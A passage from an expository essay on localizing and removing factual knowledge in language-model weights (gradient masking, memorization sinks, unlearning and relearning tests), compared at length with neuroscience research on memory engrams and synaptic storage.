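After training, the developers permanently set the reserved weights to zero. Shilov and colleagues used this method to remove biology knowledge from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. For a given level of other knowledge, it removed more biology than leaving biology articles out of the training data, partly because the classifier used to filter articles misses some relevant text. The method reduced compute efficiency on general knowledge by about 6%.

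The relearning test gives the most direct evidence about where the knowledge was stored. After the deletion, the model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to match the biology performance of a normally trained model. A model trained without biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental science data needed the same amount. A model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a trained model's internal states on the target text, needed only 13 million. If the weights left after the deletion had still held much biology, the model should have relearned it faster than one that had seen so little of it. This is good evidence that the deletion removed most of what the model had learned about biology, though the test covers a whole field of knowledge rather than a single fact.

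Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, had less success with forced localization. They let repeated passages update only a set of memory neurons and let all other text update only the remaining neurons. Even before they removed any neurons, the model predicted new text worse than a normally trained one, partly because the remaining neurons learned nothing from the repeated passages. Removing the memory neurons made the predictions worse still, and the damage grew as training went on.

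Ghosal and colleagues attribute this second loss to co-adaptation. Neurons that learn from different texts are still active together, so each group adjusts to the other's output. They proved this happens in a simplified two-layer network. The second rule of selective gradient masking addresses this by training the other weights with the reserved ones switched off, which may explain why it worked better.

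*Memorization Sinks* trains shared neurons on all text and gives each repeated passage its own set of extra neurons, which are active only during training on that passage. Training on other text tends to erase the passage from the shared neurons but not from its own, so the memory builds up in the extra neurons. In models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, removing the extra neurons closed more than half of the gap in loss between repeated and new passages, without harming general prediction. The remaining gap implies that the shared neurons had also memorized some of the text.

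Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried to move knowledge that a model already had. They added eight experts to every layer of trained mixture-of-experts models and trained the models to use them for hazardous biology or cybersecurity. They tested Qwen3.5 on four-choice questions about hazardous biology, on which guessing scores 25%.

| State of the model | Accuracy (%) |
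|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 |
| New experts trained, then removed | 62.9 |
| The same, after cleaning the remaining weights with RMU | 32.4 |
| Cleaned model with the new experts put back | 80.8 |

The effect of removal was specific to the new experts. In another model, removing them lowered accuracy from 79.4% to 64.3%, while removing the same number of original experts left it at 78.9%. But the second row shows that much of the knowledge remained in the original weights, so moving a subject into new experts does not automatically remove it from the old ones.

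Jin and colleagues conclude from the last row that the new experts store the knowledge, because adding them back restores it. They may be partly right, but the experts could also restore access to some knowledge held in weights that were in the model all along. The cleaning changed MLP weights in a few early layers to disrupt the model's internal states on hazardous text. With the new experts in place, much of that text goes through them instead of the altered experts, so later layers may again receive states they can use.

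### Does a mask confine the information?

Even when an experimenter restricts every update to a mask, the weights inside it may be uninterpretable without the frozen weights outside it. Suppose a layer's contribution to "Paris" is $w + m$, where $w$ is frozen and $m$ is inside the mask, and planting the fact requires a total of 5. If $w$ is 2, training sets $m$ to 3, but if $w$ is 4, training sets $m$ to 1. The fact affected only $m$, so $m$ stores it in the sense this discussion began with. But copying $m = 3$ into the model with $w = 4$ gives 7, not 5, because the value of $m$ that produces the fact depends on $w$.

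This is the case in the experiments by Chang and colleagues and Lee and colleagues, who froze everything outside the mask while planting. In *LACUNA*, the mask only stopped the profiles from changing the other weights directly, because training on ordinary text updated all the weights during the same run. That text was not about the profiles, but training on it could have led the other weights to adapt to the planted ones, as in *Memorization Sinks*.

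The model may also get some answers right without having stored them individually. *LACUNA* describes email addresses as relatively predictable, presumably because many contain the person's name. A model that has learned the usual format could guess part of an address from weights outside the mask. Driver's license numbers are less predictable and so give a cleaner test. An experimenter could check both concerns by resetting the masked weights to the values they had before the data was planted, then asking the model for the data again. Anything it still got right would have to come from elsewhere.

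### Planted and natural facts

The main objection to all of these tests is that the experimenter chose the site. Ordinary training might tend to store the Eiffel Tower's city in particular places, such as the middle MLP layers, while a random mask is chosen without regard to any such tendency. A method designed to search those layers could fail on planted facts and still correctly locate facts learned in ordinary training. Conversely, a method might find planted neurons only because intensive training on one sentence made them unusual.

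Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to models trained without restrictions. They chose 10% of the vectors partly because the model then learned about as well as when they trained all its weights. This makes the planted model more realistic in how well it learns, but not in where it stores what it learned.

In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal and colleagues trained small models on 100 repeated passages that were either ordinary children's stories or stories with random tokens attached. They used integrated gradients to find neurons whose removal erased the random tokens with little other damage, but for the ordinary stories, removal was less effective and did more harm. They also proved, for a simplified model, that gradient descent is biased toward memorizing natural text with features the model already uses for general prediction. Tests that plant arbitrary strings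 may therefore make storage look more separable than it is for a fact like which city the tower is in, which is connected to much else that the model has learned.

Chang and colleagues found that their five methods ranked in the same order on planted sentences and on naturally memorized passages. A planted test can therefore help to choose between methods, although the test on natural passages relied on ablation and so has the same weaknesses as ablation.

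*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses vectors in trained models that appear to encode particular concepts, instead of artificial sites. In its experiments, existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors, whereas ablating the vectors removed the associated knowledge. This test is closer to ordinary learning than planting facts is, but it again relies on a localization method to find the reference sites, and planting was meant to avoid that reliance.

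A compromise would be to plant facts in whole neurons or attention heads, in layers where ordinary training plausibly puts them. This would be a fairer test of methods that search for neurons or layers. *LACUNA* tried masks made of whole neurons and heads, though at random positions, and the models memorized the profiles about as well.

The objection has less force against results that refute a general rule. Lee and colleagues unlearned the planted material equally well at random vectors that had played no part in learning it, so successful unlearning at a site does not always show that the information was stored there. One such counterexample is enough to refute the rule, however unusual the planted site. The result does not show where a normally trained model stores a fact such as the city of the Eiffel Tower.

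## How neuroscientists test for a memory trace

Neuroscientists were looking for stored memories in the brain long before anyone looked for facts in a language model, and they also began by removing parts. In 1904 the German zoologist Richard Semon named the memory trace the engram. Josselyn and Tonegawa (2020), in *Memory engrams*, quote his definition of an engram as an "enduring though primarily latent" change that a stimulus leaves in excitable tissue. On this account, an experience activates and changes a set of cells, and a later cue that reactivates them brings back the memory. *Tissue clearing applications in memory engram research* lists four conditions that follow from Semon's theory: an engram lasts, a cue can reactivate it, it preserves the content of the experience, and it can lie dormant between recalls. Semon declined to guess what the change consists of, and thought it hopeless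 to try with the knowledge of the time.

### Lashley's lesions

The American psychologist Karl Lashley tried to find the engram by cutting it out. In a typical experiment, he trained rats for many days to run a maze for a reward, then removed pieces of cortex, the brain's outer layer, and tested the rats again. The pieces varied in size and location. Rats that lost more cortex remembered the route less well, but which part they lost made no difference. Lashley called the first result mass action, and he called the idea that one part of the cortex can do the work of another equipotentiality. Both ideas were older than these experiments, and *The Hebb Synapse Before Hebb* traces mass action to the French physiologist Pierre Flourens in 1824. After more than 30 years, Lashley had found no engram and called it elusive.

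Josselyn and Tonegawa suggest two reasons for the failure. A rat can solve a familiar maze in several ways, for example by sight or by a memorized series of turns, so it may still succeed after losing one of them. Lashley may also have searched the wrong region for this kind of memory. The size of the lesions probably mattered too. A lesion destroys every cell in one patch, but the cells that serve a memory are thinly scattered among others. Liu, Ramirez and colleagues (2012) report in *Optogenetic stimulation of a hippocampal engram activates fear memory recall* that only 2% to 4% of the main cells in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus, become active when an animal is in any one place.

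Lashley's student Donald Hebb proposed that cells active together during an experience strengthen their connections and form an assembly, so that activity in some of them can later reactivate the rest. This theory fits the maze results because losing some of the cells would weaken the memory without erasing it.

### The criteria

Josselyn and Tonegawa describe four kinds of evidence for an engram:

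- *Observation.* The same cells are active during learning and recall more often than chance would predict, and learning leaves a lasting change in them.
- *Loss of function.* Disabling these cells after learning impairs recall, which makes them necessary.
- *Gain of function.* Activating them artificially produces recall without any natural cue, which makes them sufficient.
- *Mimicry.* Researchers create an engram of something that never happened, and the animal acts on it.

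The cells should also be specific to the memory. Disabling a similar number of other cells should leave recall intact, and activating cells linked to a different experience should not trigger recall of this memory.

Josselyn and Tonegawa adapted this scheme from earlier work on synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. Martin, Grimwood and Morris (2000), in *Synaptic plasticity and memory*, set out tests of the hypothesis that memories are stored as changes in the strength of synapses. Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019), in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, summarize the four tests. Learning should produce detectable changes in synapses (detectability). Preventing these changes should prevent learning (anterograde intervention), and interfering with them afterwards should erase the memory (retrograde intervention). Making the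 same changes in an animal that never had the experience should give it the memory (mimicry).

Mimicry is the hardest test because the experimenter has to create the memory rather than rely on one the animal has already formed. Researchers use the term loosely, though. Liu and colleagues call their study a mimicry experiment, but it reactivated a memory the mice had learned normally.

### Killing and reactivating cells

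Many modern experiments use fear conditioning. A mouse receives a shock to its feet after a tone, or in a particular chamber, and later freezes when it hears the tone or returns to the chamber.

Han, Josselyn and colleagues published the first loss-of-function test of this kind in 2009. Before training mice to fear a tone, they used a virus to add extra CREB to a small random set of neurons in the lateral amygdala, a region involved in fear. CREB is a protein that makes neurons more excitable and so more likely to become part of an engram. The virus also let the researchers kill only these neurons after training. The mice then froze less at the tone, as if they had lost the memory. Killing a similar number of neurons without extra CREB did not have this effect, and the mice could still learn a new fear, so the amygdala as a whole still worked. The experiment shows that a memory can depend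 on a small set of cells. It is weaker evidence about how much an ordinary memory depends on such a set, because the researchers had steered this one into the cells they planned to kill.

Liu and colleagues tested sufficiency in the dentate gyrus. They used mice whose active neurons produced a light-sensitive channel, but only when the researchers withheld the drug doxycycline from them. The experiment had three stages:

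1. The mice spent five days getting used to chamber A, with pulses of light into the dentate gyrus. They hardly froze.
2. The researchers withdrew the drug for two days and gave the mice shocks in chamber B, which labeled the cells that were active there.
3. With the mice back on the drug, the researchers returned them to chamber A for five days and switched the light on and off.

The mice now froze when the light was on, although they had never received a shock in chamber A. The table shows how much of the time they and the control groups froze.

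| Group | Freezing with the light on |
|---|---|
| Main experiment, light on one side of the brain | about 15% |
| Drug withdrawn for one day instead of two | about 25% |
| Light on both sides | about 35% |
| No shock in chamber B | no increase |
| Cells labeled without the light-sensitive channel | no increase |
| Cells labeled in a harmless third chamber, shocks in B | no increase |

Mice typically freeze about 60% of the time when they return to a chamber where they received shocks, so the light produced a weaker response than the natural cue. A shorter period without the drug labels fewer unrelated cells, which may be why it helped. The last control is the most informative because these mice had a fear memory, and the light activated cells from a real experience other than the one that created that memory.

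Later experiments came closer to mimicry. In one that Josselyn and Tonegawa describe, researchers labeled cells while mice explored a harmless chamber, then activated those cells with light while the mice received shocks elsewhere. The mice later froze in the harmless chamber but not in a third one. Another experiment used no natural experience. It paired stimulation of one odor channel in the brain with stimulation of reward or punishment pathways, and the mice later approached or avoided the real odor. But in both cases, the researchers supplied an artificial experience and did not have to know what lasting changes the brain then made.

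### Weakening and strengthening synapses

These experiments all act on whole cells, so killing a neuron or making it fire affects all of its thousands of synapses. In 2015, Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues acted on synapses directly, using light to shrink synapses in the motor cortex that had recently grown as mice learned a movement task. According to Josselyn and Tonegawa, this impaired the mice's performance on that task but not on a similar one.

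Another experiment, from 2014, switched a memory off and on again. The researchers used light, instead of a tone, to activate the nerve endings that carry sound signals into the amygdala, and paired this with shocks. Rats learned to fear the light signal. A pattern of stimulation that weakens synapses then removed the fear response, and a pattern that strengthens them restored it. Abraham and colleagues point out that the memory could have been stored further along the circuit, where the signal could no longer reach it, rather than in the weakened synapses.

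A 2018 study is harder to explain in this way. Researchers gave animals two memories that shared many cells in the amygdala. Weakening or strengthening the synapses specific to one memory changed recall of that memory only. If the shared cells held both memories as wholes, changing these synapses should not have affected one memory without the other. But the synapses could still be separate routes to two memories stored elsewhere.

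### What "necessary and sufficient" leaves open

Yoshihara and Yoshihara objected in 2018 to the phrase "necessary and sufficient". In logic, A is necessary and sufficient for B if B holds exactly when A does. In neuroscience, the two words come from different experiments: silencing cells tests whether ordinary recall needs them, while activating them with light tests whether an unnatural burst of activity can trigger the behavior. Yoshihara and Yoshihara preferred to call such cells "indispensable" and "inducing". Gomez-Marin had argued in 2017 that even both results together show only that a behavior depends on a circuit, not how the circuit produces it.

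For memory, the main difficulty is that cells can pass both tests even if the lasting change is elsewhere. *CREB and neuronal selection for memory trace* raises this problem with the experiment by Liu and colleagues. The labeled cells may represent only the chamber, and activating them may trigger cells in the amygdala that store the chamber's link with the shock. *The search for a hippocampal engram* gives another example. Suppose that stimulating certain neurons makes you think of your mother, and that after a phone call the same neurons also respond to pictures of a red sports car. The neurons represent your mother, but the change that connected her with the car could be at an earlier stage of processing.

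Suddenly silencing a brain area can also impair a skill that does not require that area, by disturbing the rest of the circuit. Otchy and colleagues showed this in 2015. When they suddenly silenced the motor cortex in rats, or an area called Nif in songbirds, the animals performed learned movements or songs badly. But after permanent destruction of the same areas, the skills recovered on their own. In the birds, silencing Nif had disturbed a song-control area that receives signals from it. After a lesion of Nif, this second area returned to normal within days.

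Killing cells, as Han and colleagues did, is less open to this objection, although a test soon after the cells die could still detect a temporary disturbance. Studies that silence cells briefly need other controls. In *Deconstruction of a memory engram reveals distinct ensembles recruited at learning*, researchers labeled hippocampal cells that were active at different moments of fear conditioning. Recall fell when they silenced cells that had been active during the shock or during freezing, but not when they silenced cells that had been active before the shock or while the mouse was not freezing. The groups had similar numbers of labeled cells, so general disturbance is unlikely to explain the reduced recall. However, freezing stayed low after the silencing stopped, so some effect of the intervention outlasted the silencing.

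Engram researchers accept much of this criticism. Liu and colleagues warned that their result did not show that the labeled cells were necessary, since other parts of the hippocampus might be able to trigger the fear memory on their own. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* describes cells that pass the tests as "harboring, or at the very least processing, a component of an engram". Josselyn and Tonegawa likewise treat an engram as a set of connected groups of cells in several regions, so the dentate gyrus would hold only part of a fear memory. But the tests remain the standard. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*, a recent review, accepts a group of active cells as an engram only if inhibiting them impairs recall and reactivating them produces it.

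I think this position is reasonable as long as "engram cell" means a cell that a memory depends on. It doesn't explain what has changed in the cell.

### Do synapses hold the memory?

The best-known evidence against storage in synaptic strength comes from Ryan, Roy and colleagues (2015), in *Engram cells retain memory under retrograde amnesia*. They labeled dentate gyrus cells while mice learned to fear a chamber. Immediately afterwards they gave the mice anisomycin, which stops cells from making the proteins that lasting changes in synapses require. A day later the mice hardly froze in the chamber. But they did freeze when light activated the labeled cells, even eight days after training. These cells had weaker synapses and fewer spines (the small outgrowths that receive signals from other neurons) than the labeled cells of untreated mice.

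Researchers call such a memory a silent engram, because light can bring it back but natural cues can't. They have since found others. *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development* reports that light restored a fear that mice had learned at 17 days old and forgotten by adulthood. *A short-term memory trace persists for days in the mouse hippocampus* reports that light also restored a weak memory of an object's position that mice no longer recalled after one day.

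Ryan and colleagues propose that a memory is stored in the pattern of connections between engram cells, and that the strength of those connections determines how easily a cue can retrieve it. Consistent with this, labeled cells in different parts of the circuit were still preferentially connected in the amnesic mice, and natural cues triggered recall again after researchers used a genetic method to increase the number of spines on silent engram cells. In *Where is the engram*, Ryan suggests that changes in synaptic strength let an animal make memories more or less accessible without losing them.

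Abraham and colleagues give several reasons for caution. The experimenters had checked that the drug removed the strengthening at one set of synapses, but changes elsewhere in the circuit may have survived. The drug may also have only partly blocked protein production. A connection between two neurons is a synapse, so the proposal could still count as storage at synapses. Freezing is also a crude measure, since researchers can tell from it that a mouse is afraid but can learn little about what it remembers.

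A more radical view holds that memories are stored in molecules inside the cell, such as RNA or chemical marks on DNA. Its supporters argue partly that synapses seem too unstable to store lasting memories. Most synaptic proteins have half-lives of two to five days, and in one part of the mouse hippocampus dendritic spines last one to two weeks on average. However, a structure can outlast its parts if the cell keeps replacing them.

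Two experiments challenge the view that memories are stored in the connections between neurons. A 2014 study of Purkinje cells, a type of neuron in the cerebellum, found that the cells had learned the time interval between two signals and that the surrounding network could not account for this. In 2018 Bédécarrats and colleagues gave sea snails electric shocks to the tail on two days, which strengthened a defensive reflex. They then injected RNA from the snails' nervous systems into untrained snails, whose reflex was also stronger a day later. RNA from untrained snails had no such effect. Blocking the enzymes that attach chemical marks to DNA prevented the transfer.

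A stronger reflex is a very simple memory, though, and a general increase in excitability could produce it. In the same study, RNA from trained snails made isolated sensory neurons more excitable, but its average effect on synaptic strength was not statistically significant. Memories of particular places or events seem to require changes at only some of a neuron's synapses. Abraham and colleagues say nobody has explained how molecules in the nucleus could store a record of thousands of separate synapses.

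Researchers still disagree about how much is settled. *What is memory?* claims a "clear consensus" that engrams are stored in particular groups of synapses. O'Sullivan (2025), in *Engrams reconsidered*, a thesis supervised by Ryan, argues that nobody has clearly identified an engram or knows what one should look like. Mace, O'Sullivan and Wilson (2026), in *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience*, find strong evidence that changes in synapses affect learned behavior, but consider it unproven that synaptic strength is the only or main store. They also discuss a recent study of non-neural cells, which have no synapses. These cells responded for longer after spaced signals than after signals given all at once, just as animals remember for longer after spaced training. This makes storage inside cells more plausible, but it does not show that a mouse remembers a chamber that way. Mace and colleagues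 suggest that different memories may be stored differently, or that a memory may move from one form of storage to another over time.

Mimicry at the level of synapses would be the most direct evidence for the synaptic view, but Abraham and colleagues found very little evidence that it is possible. The closest attempt they knew of was the 2014 experiment with the light signal, but the rats in that experiment had already learned the fear.

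## Where the analogy between weights and synapses fails

Kwon and colleagues were not alone in carrying the engram over to language models. A 2025 post, ICLR Blogposts' *In Search of the Engram in LLMs*, applies the idea to two earlier studies that had not mentioned engrams. One is a 2023 study of grafting by Panigrahi and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model for a task such as judging the sentiment of a text. They then searched for a small set of weights, marked by a mask $\gamma$ of zeros and ones, that would carry the new skill back into the original model:

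$$\theta_{\text{grafted}} = \gamma \odot \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} + (1 - \gamma) \odot \theta_{\text{original}}$$

Copying 0.01% of the weights recovered more than 95% of the fine-tuned model's performance. The post calls these weights a synaptic engram and compares them with the synapses that Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues shrank in the motor cortex of mice.

The other study introduced ROME, a method the post describes as injecting a false memory. The post compares the edit with a 2015 experiment in which researchers used light to activate mouse cells representing a neutral place together with cells representing a shock. The mice then feared the place.

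Grafting is the better parallel because it compares weights before and after learning and moves only those that changed. But the search kept whichever weights worked, so another search might find a different set. Grafting also deals with skills, which are much broader than single facts. The post makes causal tracing look more like an engram experiment than it was. It describes putting the Eiffel Tower's activations into a prompt about the Colosseum. Meng and colleagues instead restored them in a prompt about the tower after hiding its name with noise.

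Salehjahromi, Zadegan and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, are more cautious and compare experimental questions: where a system represents information, how a partial cue retrieves it, how the system takes in something new, and what an intervention changes. They reject matching parts of a model to parts of a brain, and say that taking part in retrieval does not make a component an artificial hippocampus.

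The comparison works at this level because both systems can store many associations in shared connections. In the earlier linear memory, four weights stored the cities of two landmarks, and in mice, two fear memories shared many cells in the amygdala. Memories in both systems also interfere with each other, so a test that changes one memory has to check others. The analogy fails when a claim about storage depends on what a weight is.

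### One weight at every token

A synapse is a physical contact between two cells, which the brain can use repeatedly but only in that place, whereas a transformer applies the same weights at every token position. In the feed-forward formula in *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025), each row of the input is a token, and the same two matrices multiply all the rows. If "The Eiffel Tower is in" is six tokens, each MLP weight is used in six calculations at once.

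An experimenter can therefore zero an activation at "Tower" and leave the other positions alone, but a changed weight acts at "Tower", "in" and every other token. ROME keeps its edit mostly to the tower by making the edit's effect depend on the layer's input, not on the position. When causal tracing points to layer 15 at the last subject token, only the layer can be a storage site, and the token is the point in the prompt where the model uses what is stored there.

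Because a model reuses the same weights at every position, it needs only one record of the tower's city to recall it whether the tower's name comes early or late in a text. Finding that layer 15 matters at two positions is therefore not evidence of two copies. Layers and tokens each have an order, but neither order corresponds to time in a brain. As Salehjahromi and colleagues point out, layers are steps within one prediction, while tokens mark the progress of the text.

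### Different weights, same function

Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, survey the ways to change a network's weights without changing what it computes. The simplest is to reorder the neurons of a layer. An MLP layer adds up its neurons' contributions, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms:

$$\sum_{j} a_{\pi(j)}\, f(w_{\pi(j)} \cdot x) = \sum_{j} a_j\, f(w_j \cdot x)$$

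Here $w_j$ is a neuron's input vector, $a_j$ its output vector and $\pi$ any reordering. The 3,072 neurons in one layer of GPT-2 small can be arranged in more than $10^{9000}$ orders, so the number in "neuron 231 of layer 1" is only a label. This doesn't affect a claim about one model, but it complicates the transplant test. If an experimenter trains the Paris and Rome models from different random starting points, neuron 231 in one may have the same function as neuron 2,010 in the other. The experimenter would have to match up the neurons before copying any of them.

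*Rescaling a neuron.* A ReLU neuron's weights can also be rescaled without changing its contribution to the output, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha z) = \alpha\, \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for any positive $\alpha$. For example, if a neuron has an input weight of 2 and an output weight of 3, an input of 1 gives an activation of 2 and adds 6 to the logit of "Paris". Multiplying the input weight by 10 and dividing the output weight by 10 changes the activation to 20 and the output weight to 0.3, but the neuron still adds 6 to the logit.

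Ranking neurons by activation, or weights by size, would give different results for these two functionally identical models. Zeroing the neuron lowers the logit by 6 in both. The attribution score for knowledge neurons is also the same in both, because it measures a change in the answer's probability. The Activations score that Chang and colleagues tested is the same too, because it multiplies the neuron's activation by the size of its output weights, and the changes in the two cancel.

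The effect of an edit can also depend on how neurons are scaled. Suppose the activations of two neurons form the key $(1, 1)$ for the Louvre and $(1, 0)$ for the Eiffel Tower. A rank-one edit to the Louvre along its own key, without ROME's correction, also gives the tower half of the intended change. If the first neuron's activation is three times as large and its output weights are a third as large, the unedited model computes the same outputs, but the same method gives the tower nine tenths of the change. ROME's matrix $C$ compensates for the rescaling, so its edit has the same effect in both models.

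*Rotating queries and keys.* An attention score is the dot product of a query and a key, and rotating both by the same angle preserves it. Let the query be $(3, 1)$ and the key $(2, 0)$. The score is 6, all of it from the first coordinate. After a rotation by 45 degrees they become

$$q = (\sqrt2,\, 2\sqrt2), \qquad k = (\sqrt2,\, \sqrt2), \qquad q \cdot k = 2 + 4 = 6$$

Zeroing the first coordinate removes the whole score before the rotation but only a third of it afterwards. An experimenter who tested one coordinate at a time would find a single site in the original model and a distributed one in the rotated model.

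Many current models limit this freedom by using rotary position encoding, which turns queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, prove that this encoding allows only changes within fixed pairs of coordinates. For a head with 128 coordinates, that leaves 128 adjustable numbers instead of 16,384. The rotation above is still allowed if its two coordinates form a pair.

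*Rotating the residual stream.* A single rotation can also be applied to the whole model without changing its output. Every matrix that writes to the stream must include the rotation and every matrix that reads from it must undo it, from the embeddings to the final output, as *ARO* (2026) describes. The normalization step must also be compatible, and *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) works out when it is. *SliceGPT* (2024) uses this kind of rotation to compress models. The table lists the four changes.

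| Change | When the function stays exactly the same | What loses its fixed meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder neurons | All neurons in the layer use the same non-linear function | A neuron's number |
| Rescale a neuron's input and output weights | With ReLU, but not with GELU, a smoother alternative | The size of an activation or a weight |
| Rotate queries and keys | Any rotation without rotary encoding, only within pairs with it | A single query or key coordinate |
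| Rotate the residual stream | With RMSNorm, once its scaling factors are part of the neighboring matrices | A single stream coordinate |

Mistral-7B as a whole depends on a single weight, but rotating the residual stream would spread even that weight's effect across many weights, and zeroing any one of them would probably do little. So the value of one weight can record a fact only relative to the other weights around it. Claims about neurons are safer, because the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately and an arbitrary rotation of the neurons would change the result. Claims about directions also hold, provided the directions rotate along with the matrices.

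Brains can also perform the same function by different means. Mace and colleagues call this degeneracy, and mention that it has made the workings of a circuit of about 30 neurons in the crustacean stomach hard to determine. But nobody can list the exact exchanges that would leave a brain's function unchanged, as one can for a transformer.

### Equal models that learn differently

The choice among equivalent weights still matters once training resumes. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, shows this with a model that multiplies two weights, $f = ab$. One copy starts at $(1, 1)$ and the other at $(10, 0.1)$, so both compute 1. The optimizer Adam, which adjusts its steps to the size of the gradients, lowers every weight by about the same amount on its first step. If that amount is 0.01, the copies now compute

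$$0.99 \times 0.99 = 0.9801, \qquad 9.99 \times 0.09 = 0.8991$$

In a language model with 123.8 million parameters, rescaling pairs of matrices in this way barely changed the loss when training resumed, but by the end of training it had raised perplexity by 3.78.

The scale of a model's weight matrices can confound relearning tests, which supply some of the best evidence about whether an edit removed a fact or only hid it. If one edited model relearns "Paris" faster than another, it may have kept more of the old fact, or its matrices may just be scaled in a way that speeds up training. Kim found that rebalancing each pair of matrices to equal overall size brought perplexity back to within 0.02 of the unaltered run. Researchers could rebalance edited models the same way before comparing how fast they relearn.

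### No tag from the moment of learning

Engram experiments depend on marking cells while the animal learns. As *Distinct spatial distribution of potentiated dendritic spines* explains, certain genes, including *c-fos* and *Arc*, switch on briefly after a neuron is active. Researchers attach a fluorescent marker or a light-sensitive channel to these genes and can then find or control the same cells days later. They select the cells by their activity during learning, before they know which ones are needed for recall.

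A finished model has no record of which neurons were active when it learned a fact. Its weights are the combined result of all its training texts, thousands of which will have mentioned the Eiffel Tower. Observing which neurons respond to "Eiffel Tower" in the finished model gives evidence about recall rather than learning. Elhelo and colleagues could track when facts appeared in OLMo only because its developers had saved intermediate versions.

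The closest substitute for a tag is the difference between the weights before and after the model learns a fact, as in grafting. Developers could also record how much each weight changes during training on texts about the tower. This record would improve on the biological tag by marking change and not just activity. It would not be enough to show where the fact is stored, because later training on other texts may move or overwrite what the earlier updates stored.

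The biological tag marks cells that were active, and only a further measurement shows which of them changed. In *Synaptic potentiation of engram cells is necessary and sufficient*, Cardozo, de Sousa and colleagues (2025) trained mice to fear a chamber and measured the strength of synapses onto cells in the amygdala. Only the tagged cells had stronger synapses. But when mice first spent a night getting used to the chamber, so that the shock did not teach them to fear it, about as many cells were tagged and their synapses were no stronger.

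### Weights that stay put and synapses that don't

A model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, whereas synapses keep changing. *Linking spontaneous and stimulated spine dynamics* reports that synapses grow and shrink considerably over hours and days, even without any learning directed at them, although the average size across many synapses stays very steady. According to *Functional synaptic connectivity shapes spine stability in the hippocampus*, how a memory could outlast such changes is still only partly understood. This question doesn't arise for a model in use.

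Recall can also change a biological memory. In one such process, called reconsolidation, a recalled memory becomes open to alteration before it stabilizes again. Repeated tests without a shock can also teach a mouse that the chamber is safe. In the mice that Cardozo and colleagues studied, this kind of training reversed the strengthening of the tagged cells' synapses. Answering a question doesn't change a model's weights, so the order of the tests doesn't matter as long as each starts from a fresh prompt.

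### Does a locus survive further training?

Weights change when developers train a model further, so a locus might move. *Navigating by Old Maps* examines this in Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B. At intervals during fine-tuning, the researchers searched for the circuit behind a task, meaning the components and connections that the model's answers depend on. They added up how far the causal effects of the connections had shifted since fine-tuning began. The table gives this distance for Mistral-7B, in units of $10^{-5}$.

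| Task | Attention | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing a repeated pattern | 1.65 | 0.84 |
| Rearranging a list | 1.54 | 0.74 |
| FEVER, a set of factual statements | 1.15 | 0.46 |
| zsRE, a set of factual questions | 1.20 | 0.41 |

The MLP circuits generally shifted less than the attention circuits, and least of all on factual tasks. But they shifted even when the researchers used only examples that the model had answered correctly from the start. On a task about choosing pronouns, they shifted slightly more than the attention circuits.

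The study also tested whether a circuit found before training helps to choose which components to update. On arithmetic, updating 800 components from this original circuit worked no better than updating 800 random ones. A circuit found after fine-tuning was a much better guide, but it was available only after the training it was supposed to guide. For unlearning biology, the original circuit had a small advantage over random components, with a forgetting score of 0.736 against 0.716.

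Other work has found more stability. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama-3.1-8B before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. Each model judged statements such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and the researchers patched activations between true and false versions. The resulting maps of effects by layer and token correlated between the two models at 0.98 or more on almost every dataset. This slightly overstates the agreement, because the researchers set all effects in the lower half of the range to zero before comparing. Activations from the original model also nearly always worked when patched into the trained one, while the reverse often failed, so the later training had added representations without discarding the old ones.

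*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that the same kind of training also left the attention heads that retrieve answers in Llama-3.1-8B essentially unchanged. But in *Moir* (2026), the causal tracing peak in Qwen3-8B moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction training, though the peaks in the other models stayed roughly the same.

On balance, the region that matters for factual recall usually survives further training, but none of these studies shows that the record of a single fact does. The components in *Navigating by Old Maps* are whole weight matrices, and a matrix can stay in the circuit while the tower's direction inside it changes completely. A more direct test would be to record the weight difference between the Paris and Rome models, train the Paris model further on unrelated text, and then add the difference to its weights. If the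 answer still changes to "Rome" and other facts stay intact, the old record is still usable where it was originally stored.

### Signs and learning rules

Most neurons in the brain either excite all the cells they connect to or inhibit them all. A neuron in a model can do both. Its output vector can raise the logit of "Paris" and lower that of "Rome", and training can turn a positive weight into a negative one. ROME relies on this. In the earlier two-neuron example, the edit changed the tower's location to Rome and kept the Louvre in Paris by giving one neuron a new weight of −1. A brain would need a separate inhibitory cell to do the same, so the smallest change that stores a fact in a model may not correspond to any small change in a brain.

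The ICLR Blogposts essay finds a closer match in the learning rule. Hebb's proposal about cells that are active together is usually written as $\Delta w_{ij} = \eta\, x_i y_j$, where $x_i$ and $y_j$ are the activities of the two cells and $\eta$ is a learning rate. Leaving out the correction by $C$, ROME's update has a similar form:

$$\Delta W \propto (v_{\text{Rome}} - W k)\, k^{\top}$$

Hebb's rule and ROME both change a weight by a product of two terms, one for each side of the connection. In Hebb's rule the second term is the receiving cell's activity, but in ROME it is the difference between the layer's present output and a target, which is found by working backwards from the answer "Rome" through all the later layers. The correction by $C$ takes ROME further from Hebb's rule, because it makes the change to one weight depend on how all the neurons in the layer vary together.

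Ordinary training changes weights in response to prediction errors. If a model already predicts "Paris" as the Eiffel Tower's location with near certainty, another sentence stating that fact activates its neurons as strongly as before but barely changes its weights. High activity is therefore poor evidence that a neuron's weights learned the fact, even if an experimenter could observe the model during training.

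### Cells are the wrong size for an edit

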